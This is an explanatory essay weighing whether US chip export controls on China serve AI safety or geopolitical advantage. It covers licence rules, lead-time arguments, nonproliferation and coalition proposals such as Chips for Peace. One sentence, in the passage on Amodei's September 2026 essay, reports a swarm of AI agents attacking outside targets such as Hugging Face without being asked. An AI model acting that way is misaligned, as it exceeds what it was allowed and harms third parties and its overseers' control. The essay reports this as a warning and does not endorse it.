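# Whether chip export controls on China serve AI safety or only geopolitical advantage

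## What the chip export controls are and what serving safety would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions are export controls, legal rules that forbid sending an item abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The department can block or allow advanced chip exports without input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

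People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether the export controls serve safety. Some say they do, because the controls slow the race between the United States and China and keep dangerous capabilities in fewer hands. Others see the controls as a tool of American dominance and say they lack the duties, above all on American companies, that would make them a safety policy.

### Why a government can control chips

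An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Data and algorithms are information and can be copied in full, but compute comes mostly from specialised chips. These are physical goods, so a government can intervene when they are manufactured, packed or shipped.

The small number of companies involved also helps. A handful of firms design the leading AI chips, with Nvidia well ahead of AMD and the rest. Nearly all of them use one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Other toolmakers, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply hard-to-replace equipment for other steps.

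Most of these companies are not American, so Washington reaches them through law and diplomacy. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly all advanced chip factories do. On the diplomatic side, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own equipment restrictions in 2023, and BIS then widened the American list, apparently to match them, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) noted.

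Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, also takes thousands of chips. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich spoke of data centres that might one day hold millions. A thief who copies a finished model once has all its capabilities, but a smuggler would have to get thousands of chips past customs to train one. That difference is the main reason people who want to limit the spread of AI capability keep focusing on hardware.

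The physical argument is incomplete, though, because a developer can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. In the same discussion, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also put Malaysia's recent growth in data centres at around three gigawatts, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and attributed much of that growth to Chinese demand.

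### How a control works

Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, is a good example of how the controls work because BIS has changed how it treats the chip and explained the change in detail.

The process starts with a measurement. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers operated on

An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A seller therefore cannot lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different number format.

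If a chip's rating passes a threshold (the main one since 2023 has been a total processing performance, or TPP, of 4,800), the exporter needs a licence to send it to any of a long list of countries. The exporter also needs a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company takes delivery.

A chip that needs a licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application after consulting other agencies, normally the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The decision depends mostly on the review policy BIS has published for that kind of item. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved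 direct exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can fetch data from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, far exceed the first.

The exporter must also certify, among other things, that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their own chips. Officials still presume denial for re-exports of the H200 from a third country and for sales of it to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Even so, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Much of the effect of a presumption of denial comes from discouraging companies from applying.

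Besides the limits on which chips China can buy, separate rules on chipmaking equipment limit which chips it can make for itself. Whether these rules apply depends on the tool and the factory. In 2023, for example, BIS added controls on equipment for producing certain chips below a 16-nanometre threshold, a measure of how fine the manufacturing process is.

Rented computing power needed another kind of rule, since no chip crosses the Chinese border. In November 2026, BIS adopted one based on how a data centre uses its chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule can also apply after delivery. If a data centre takes on a large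 Chinese customer a year after its chips arrive, for example, its owner or operator must then seek permission.

The limit of twelve million equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the conversion from the technology site TechCrunch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 in about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, whose peak speed is close to that of an H100. The same work would have taken about five months on 750 such chips. The limit therefore allows a patient developer to train a respectable model, but not one at the frontier. The rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across "linked" ones that share resources or workloads. On that wording, a company that only wants to run finished models might spread them over several unconnected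 sites and stay under the limit at each.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes them as restricting China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. Under the original rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the calculating power of its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

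On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with two rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) for chips and a companion rule for chipmaking equipment, both listed in its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The chip rule stopped using connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to prevent buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small, dense chips. Mondaq reported that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch chips reaching China through other countries.

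Nvidia designed to the new line as well. Its H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, and memory speed matters a great deal when a company is running a model that already exists. BIS had written its threshold mainly with calculation in mind. (It turned to memory in December 2024, when it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.)

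In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious rule that covered the whole world, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared it to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. The firm's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. A group around the United States had almost free access to chips, arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model.

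On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The older controls on China stayed in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that cloud providers who let Chinese companies train models on advanced chips might be helping a military or weapons programme (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). This warning was only guidance, and it set no threshold or general licence requirement.

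Policy on individual chips changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the trade. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from such chip sales to China. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The January 2026 rule on case-by-case review put the licensing part of that decision into law.

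Ten months later the direction changed again. On 16 November 2026 BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Besides the new control on overseas data centres, it contains a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk that chips will move on to China. Those five joined about 40 countries that already needed licences, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in the five new countries if their suppliers file reports. Data centres that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and it narrowed the ways in which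 chip factories can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, a change that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out for the industry. (American official documents of late 2026 write "super intelligence" where earlier ones wrote "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order. The technology they cover is the same.)

Congress may go further. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that reveals their location. The Match Act would have American officials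 negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers. None of the three was law yet. Nvidia had told investors that it had stopped selling the H200s it had licences to sell.

### What it would mean to serve safety

Here, AI safety means lowering the chance that AI causes large-scale harm through loss of control, accident or misuse, whoever builds it. Geopolitical advantage means a gain in a state's military, economic or political power relative to a rival.

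Under these definitions, advantage is relative. If the United States and China both held back their most powerful models for a year of testing, neither would gain on the other, but both might be much safer. An American model that escapes its developer's control is also as much a safety failure as a Chinese model that does.

Safety and geopolitical advantage overlap. A government that used AI to build a biological weapon would threaten both its rivals' power and everyone's survival. Better targeting software for a Chinese fighter jet affects only geopolitical advantage, unless someone can show how it makes a catastrophe more likely. Some readers will find this distinction too sharp, because they think a world under an authoritarian state with very powerful AI would itself be the catastrophe. That argument is worth considering, but including it in the definition of safety would settle the dispute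 in advance.

Much of the disagreement over chip controls comes from confusing policymakers' motives, the design of the rules, and the rules' effects.

Motive is the hardest of these to establish and probably the least useful. Officials want several things at once, and several offices may help write the same rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule under its own name, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law also shapes the reasons officials give, because BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a statute about national security and foreign policy. An official worried about runaway AI would still have to justify a chip rule in those terms.

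An export control's design is what its text requires people to do, including which chips and buyers it covers and on what conditions. Anyone can check the design by reading the text. A rule that makes a sale depend on the buyer's military ties differs in design from one that makes it depend on how the buyer tests its models, even if both block the same shipment.

The effect of the export controls is the difference between what happens under them and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe the latter, so informed people can look at the same chip shipments and disagree about what the controls achieved.

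An export control's effect on safety can differ from the motive behind it. Suppose that American officials refuse to let a Chinese company buy 20,000 chips, solely to keep the Chinese army behind. The company had planned to train a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and then to release it as an open-weight model, with its trained parameters published so that anyone could run or alter it. Without the chips, the model comes out two years late, and by then the firms that sell synthetic DNA have learned to screen their orders. The refusal lowered the risk of a catastrophe, though the officials did not intend that. Now suppose instead that the officials refuse the sale because they fear exactly this kind of model. The company rents chips in a third country, makes up the lost weeks by cutting its safety tests, and publishes the model on schedule. In this case the refusal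 leaves the world slightly worse off than if the officials had done nothing.

An official's statement about beating China or about catastrophic risk does not show whether the controls serve safety. Nearly everyone accepts that the controls are meant to give the United States an advantage. The dispute is over whether they also make a catastrophe less likely, and the answer may differ between versions of the policy, which BIS loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November.

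Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **What do the rules ask for?** If their conditions deal with supply, military use and diversion, and with nothing that a developer does to keep a model under control, then any gain in safety has to arrive as a by-product.

2. **Do the controls slow Chinese AI?** Most of the safety case runs through delay. Smuggled chips, rented chips, home-made chips and more efficient training could each eat into it.

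3. **Does a larger lead make developers more careful?** A lead is the time, in months, by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. A developer with a year in hand can afford to stop and test. It can also spend the year pulling further ahead, or racing a competitor across town.

4. **What has the United States done with its lead?** American companies have been in front throughout the period of the controls, so there is a record to examine as well as a theory.

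5. **What do the controls do to cooperation with China?** Some dangers may need an agreement between the two governments. The controls might give Beijing a reason to bargain, or convince it that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China down.

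## The case that a lead over China buys time for safety

The main safety argument for the chip controls is that a developer with a rival close behind has little time to be careful, and widening the gap gives it more. The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises.

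1. **Frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute.** Better algorithms reduce the amount, but researchers find them by running experiments, which takes compute too. A developer short of chips cannot easily invent its way out of the shortage.
2. **Export controls deny that compute to Chinese developers.** The controls can leak and still work. Smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but the most powerful models will need far more.
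3. **The American lead therefore grows.** This also requires American companies to stop rivals from stealing or copying their finished models.
4. **A leader with a large lead feels less pressure to skip safety work.** Its managers can delay a release without losing the market, and lawmakers can demand tests without fearing that China will overtake.
5. **The leader uses that slack.** It spends the extra months testing its models and learning to control them, when it could have spent them getting further ahead.

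*How much the controls slow Chinese AI* tests premises 1 to 3, and *Whether a larger lead makes developers more careful* tests premise 4. Two sections address premise 5. *What the rules themselves ask for* covers the law, since a rule could require the leader to spend its time on safety, and *What the United States has done with its lead* covers the country's record.

The five premises don't explain why the leader should be American, since a Chinese company two years ahead would have the same extra time for safety. Supporters favor an American lead because the United States is already ahead and because they distrust what an authoritarian government would do with very powerful AI.

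### What a lead can pay for

An American developer that is 18 months ahead of its closest Chinese rival could stop improving its models for 12 months to find out whether they are safe, and still be 6 months ahead if the rival kept working at its usual pace. If the developer's lead were only 4 months, the same pause would leave it 8 months behind.

In general:

lead left = lead at the start − (length of pause × rival's relative speed)

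The relative speed is 1 if the rival carries on as before, and lower if the leader's pause slows the rival as well.

Few people would want to use up the whole lead on a pause. If a government has an 18-month lead and insists on staying a year ahead, it can pause for only 6 months. The people most alarmed by Chinese AI will tend to want to keep the largest margin, so they may support the controls to gain a lead but never think the moment is right to pause.

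How long a pause the American lead can cover could depend heavily on how fast Chinese developers advance during it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers. They learn from American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), and they save compute by adopting methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers paused, Chinese developers would lose some of that help. If they then advanced at half speed, they would gain only six months during a 12-month pause, which today's lead would just about cover. Half speed is only an illustration, and Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models for a while.

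The article also considers a milder kind of caution, in which American companies keep building but test each new model for six months longer before releasing it. Chinese developers would then wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. If that is right, a leader can be somewhat cautious even with a small lead, which weakens the claim that careful development has to wait for tighter chip controls. The controls still play a part, because China's shortage of chips is one of the reasons the article gives for why a slower America would probably stay ahead.

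A lead can also improve safety without any slowdown in research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders keep this head start only until a less careful developer releases a comparable model, so each extra month of lead gives them another month to repair their systems. This may be the strongest version of the argument, because the leader has to delay only a product's wide release and can keep improving it. It works better for software than for biology, where new vaccines and other defences take much longer to reach people.

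### How Amodei has made the case

Amodei argues for the controls on grounds of both safety and power, and the balance between the two has shifted since 2025.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that seemed to have cost very little, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs fitted an existing downward trend. He thought AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would still take millions of chips. If China got those chips, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI on both sides, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its effort into military uses. If it did not, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead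 into a lasting one. This argument is mainly about geopolitical advantage, with little about accidents or loss of control.

Days later, in the ChinaTalk transcript *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider (2025) put it to Amodei that people who worry about AI safety, Amodei included, had warned against a race for years, and that the controls looked like a way of running one. Amodei answered with the lead-time argument. If the two countries are level, he said, both will rationally keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value. Lawmakers face the same pressure. Opponents of AI safety bills say that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and Amodei thinks they are right.

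He thinks a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding the other side back. Speeding up takes away time that developers need to be careful. Export controls slow the other side instead, so they ease the conflict between staying ahead and being careful. With a two-year lead, he suggested, American developers might spend six months making their systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He called this his best guess and admitted it might be futile.

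Amodei preferred relying on a lead over China to relying on an agreement with it, because a single law can bind all the companies in one country but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought cooperation was worth trying but expected little from it without much stronger evidence that AI endangers everyone.

His reply to the worry that China will build its own chips also depends on timing. He accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, the controls only have to work for a few years, but if powerful AI takes 20 years, they may give China a reason to build a chip industry that is ready by then.

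Amodei wanted to ban the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits. He worried less about Chinese companies renting chips, since a supplier can cut off access at any moment, though he thought the government would eventually have to stop large-scale rentals. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve, so the controls could not be a permanent solution. He hoped the United States would use the time to negotiate an international arrangement from a position of strength.

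A year later, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gave both kinds of reason in separate parts. In the part on how governments might use AI to seize power, he asks democracies not to sell the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, because it could use them to build a totalitarian state and perhaps win a war. He compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. The danger in this argument comes from a government that has full control of its AI.

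At the end of the essay, Amodei rules out stopping AI development because authoritarian states would carry on, but he thinks that denying them chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to work more carefully. He expects them to slow down only slightly, since they would still have to move fast enough to win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would also have to restrain competition among the democracies' own companies. Without them, an American developer that slowed down would lose ground to other American developers, however far behind China was. The argument therefore depends on domestic regulation as well as export controls, and Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both.

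Amodei returned to the argument about power in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, coordinated among allies, and backed the Match Act and AI Overwatch Act then before Congress. He also called for mandatory outside testing of American frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones, but he did not make these measures a condition of the export controls, or the reverse.

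By September, Amodei no longer thought slight moderation was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. He also backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

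Under the September proposal, developers would use up some of their lead by slowing down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. By the formula above, developers who work at half speed for two years lose 12 months of lead if their rivals keep their usual pace, which is more than the six or seven months ChinaTalk thinks they have. An extra year or two therefore requires a larger lead, a rival that slows down when the leader does, or an agreement with China. Amodei wants to try for an agreement too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes the international step of his plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposes American legislation with outside audits and limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself.

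Some of the criticism applies more to the argument about power than to the argument about safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. The lead-time argument can survive these doubts, because developers may feel pressure from a rival even if the prize is smaller than they think. But someone who doubts that a Chinese lead would be a disaster has less reason to make careful development wait until America is far ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

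### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic sets out a programme based on this case. It says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 if they act soon, and it describes two futures.

| | If the United States tightens its controls | If it leaves the loopholes open |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models trail by only a few months |
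| **Chips** | Better-funded enforcement hampers smuggling and offshore training, and Chinese chipmakers stay years behind | Chinese developers buy, smuggle and rent American chips |
| **World market** | Chinese AI companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| **Cybersecurity** | Democracies use AI to close off routes of attack | Chinese military hackers get further into vital infrastructure |
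| **Influence** | Democracies set the norms for AI and have more leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape the norms |

Anthropic says China is close to the frontier because its developers work around the controls by getting chips through smuggling and overseas data centres, and by copying American models through distillation, sometimes using thousands of fraudulent accounts. In the paper, Anthropic therefore asks the government to close the gaps in the chip and equipment controls, punish and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It expresses stronger concern about overseas data centres than Amodei had in early 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security moved against them six months after the paper appeared.

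Most of the paper is about power, and warns of automated repression inside China, drone swarms, cyberattacks and a military balance that shifts in Beijing's favour. The safety argument is a short passage on "neck-and-neck" competition. If Chinese developers are level or close behind, private companies in both countries will probably feel pressure to release models before taking prudent safety measures. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. These are the two mechanisms in premise 4.

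The paper gives no example of an American company that skipped a test, or of a law that failed, because of Chinese competition. In this passage, it says instead that Chinese developers publish fewer safety evaluations and that their models comply more readily with dangerous requests. This supports a different claim, that Chinese models are less safe, which would matter even without a race.

In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. The paper estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead now, so the gap in that scenario is much like today's. How developers behave today is therefore evidence of how they behave with a narrow lead.

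In the good future, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. Anthropic also expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. But the paper explains in detail how to get a lead and says much less about how to use it. It does not say how much of the lead American developers should give up for extra testing, and none of its policy requests places a safety duty on them. Amodei did give a figure in his interview, six months out of a two-year lead.

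### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from much of what it asks for. It sells access to frontier models, and the controls limit the compute available to companies that might sell similar models for less. Action against distillation would protect its products from copying, and a government campaign to export American AI would help it find customers. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models, and he added DeepSeek to the short list of companies able to make them.

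In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is now ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also cites the company's claim to a potential market of $30 trillion and two consecutive profitable quarters. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

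Anthropic also presents the case differently to different audiences. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that AI companies have a responsibility to put American national security first. An advocate has good reason to talk to senators about security, and Anthropic may sincerely believe both the safety and security arguments. The company also gave up some sales in September 2025 by barring Chinese-owned companies from its services, even those operating outside China.

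A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and the premises about chips can be checked against evidence from people who have no such interest. Premise 5 is more of a problem because it predicts that companies like Anthropic will use a larger lead for safety, and Anthropic's own assurance is weak evidence for that.

### The separate argument from nonproliferation

Another safety argument for the controls applies whichever country is ahead. Any organisation that trains a very capable model might lose control of it, have it stolen or release it carelessly. If the controls keep some organisations from training such models, there are fewer chances for this to happen. This is an argument for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups.

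Suppose that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company. With five American companies and the Chinese one, the yearly risk is about 5.9 per cent. Without the Chinese company, it is about 4.9 per cent. The risk would fall by the same amount if any one of the American companies dropped out instead, even the leader, because the calculation does not include nationality or the size of anyone's lead.

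The benefit is larger if the excluded developer is more dangerous than the rest. If the Chinese company had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.7 per cent, and excluding the company would cut it roughly in half. Anthropic's complaints about Chinese safety testing are relevant here, as is its point that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But the same paper notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from publishing their best models.

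The benefit is smaller if developers tend to fail together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that AI companies use similar methods to train and control their models, so those methods may fail in several places at once. If one shared flaw would cause a catastrophe at all six companies, removing one of them would do little to reduce the risk.

Falling costs also limit what chip controls can do for nonproliferation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold a year. If the number of chips falls at the same rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 6,000 in two years. That is far fewer than the roughly 50,000 he thought DeepSeek had in early 2025, some of them probably smuggled. The controls can therefore delay the spread of a particular capability, but not for long. The delay still helps if others use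 it to prepare, as in the earlier example of companies learning to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The nonproliferation and lead-time arguments can also support different policies. If the United States let companies sell chips freely to a dozen friendly countries, its lead over China might not change, but several of those countries might start developing their own frontier models. Someone worried about the number of developers would want conditions on those sales and limits on who may train the most dangerous models inside the United States.

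## The case for controls as part of a coalition with safety duties

The nonproliferation argument applies to every developer, so it gives the states that control the chips a reason to restrain both China and themselves. Some supporters of chip controls want to do both through a coalition, in which allied states control chips together, regulate their own AI, and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the same rules.

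The best-known version of this case is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI before he became research director at the Institute for Law & AI. O'Keefe modeled it on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to spread civilian nuclear technology under international supervision.

### How Chips for Peace would work

Member states would make three commitments.

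1. They regulate their own frontier AI. Developers test each new model for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, before they release it. A model with no such capabilities falls outside the agreement. A dangerous one may still reach the public with safeguards, or under tighter limits if safeguards are not enough. Governments find the developers by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing.
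2. They share the benefits. The states that gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that help those likely to gain least, especially in the global South. These could include cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, data centres for running them, or cash. The recipients take the lead in deciding what they want.
3. They keep high-risk models away from non-members. Export controls on chips are one tool for this. Others are better protection of model weights against theft and, more speculatively, mechanisms inside chips that block certain uses. O'Keefe thinks the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western allies agreed during the Cold War on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc.

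Each commitment would be weak without the others. If one country regulated its developers strictly, others could attract them with looser rules. The nonproliferation commitment prevents this by denying chips to countries that try. Regulation and export limits cost members money, and benefit-sharing offsets some of that cost. Regulation also gives countries with no AI industry some protection from AI accidents abroad.

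Suppose Kenya joined the coalition. It would pass a law on frontier models, which might not affect any Kenyan company today, and report its largest data centres. In return, it might get a subsidised data centre and models that work well in Swahili. If it then let a company that had failed safety tests elsewhere train a model in Nairobi, it could lose its supply of new chips.

In the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), the host asked whether the proposal was technological neocolonialism, with rich countries telling everyone else to trust them. O'Keefe said he took the criticism very seriously and had put benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation because of it. He thought it unrealistic, and perhaps immoral, for the United States to expect other countries to go along without offering them anything. But he wasn't sure what good benefit-sharing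 would look like.

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Instead, members would negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works similarly. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services, police and diplomats to catch members that did not comply. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

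Expulsion would be a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips. It would be much harder to use against the United States, which designs most of the chips, hosts most of the leading developers, and would do much of the policing. The allies would have some power, because Nvidia cannot make its best chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on American military protection. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of stronger members. Without them, the agreement would bind the United States only as long as it chose to comply.

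### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

O'Keefe also draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Highly enriched uranium is hard to make, so states that control it can control who builds bombs. O'Keefe wants control of chips to work the same way for frontier AI.

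He concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Uranium has two main uses, energy and weapons, while people use various kinds of chips in phones, games consoles and much else. Uranium is also dangerous to carry around, which makes limits on it easier to accept. Limits on computing power therefore take more away from people and need a stronger justification.

Verification may be harder too. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but finding chips doesn't show whether they are used to forecast the weather or to train a model that designs pathogens. Researchers have proposed hardware that could prove how someone used a chip without revealing the user's secrets. Nobody yet knows how well it would withstand a government determined to cheat, or whether members could afford the checks.

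O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may instead build their own models for military reasons, or regulate a national champion leniently. A state that both develops and regulates AI has little reason to restrain itself. Arms control bodies also tend to be short of money, and O'Keefe offers no ready solution to that problem.

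O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. The strongest reason to admit China is that it may learn to make its own advanced chips. If it does, he writes, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China was a member. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard Law School student's response to O'Keefe, recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because excluding them might create a rival bloc. On this view, the coalition should admit countries because they could undermine it from outside, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a coalition of democracies.

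### A way back to chips for excluded countries

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, puts more weight on how an excluded country could regain access. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied. A country found not to comply could change its rules and ask the members to reassess it.

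This would give China a choice. The controls in force when he wrote cut China off from advanced chips however its developers behaved, while his agreement would let it regain access by giving assurances that others could verify. He accepts that Beijing might see the agreement as another hostile act. He still thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely start.

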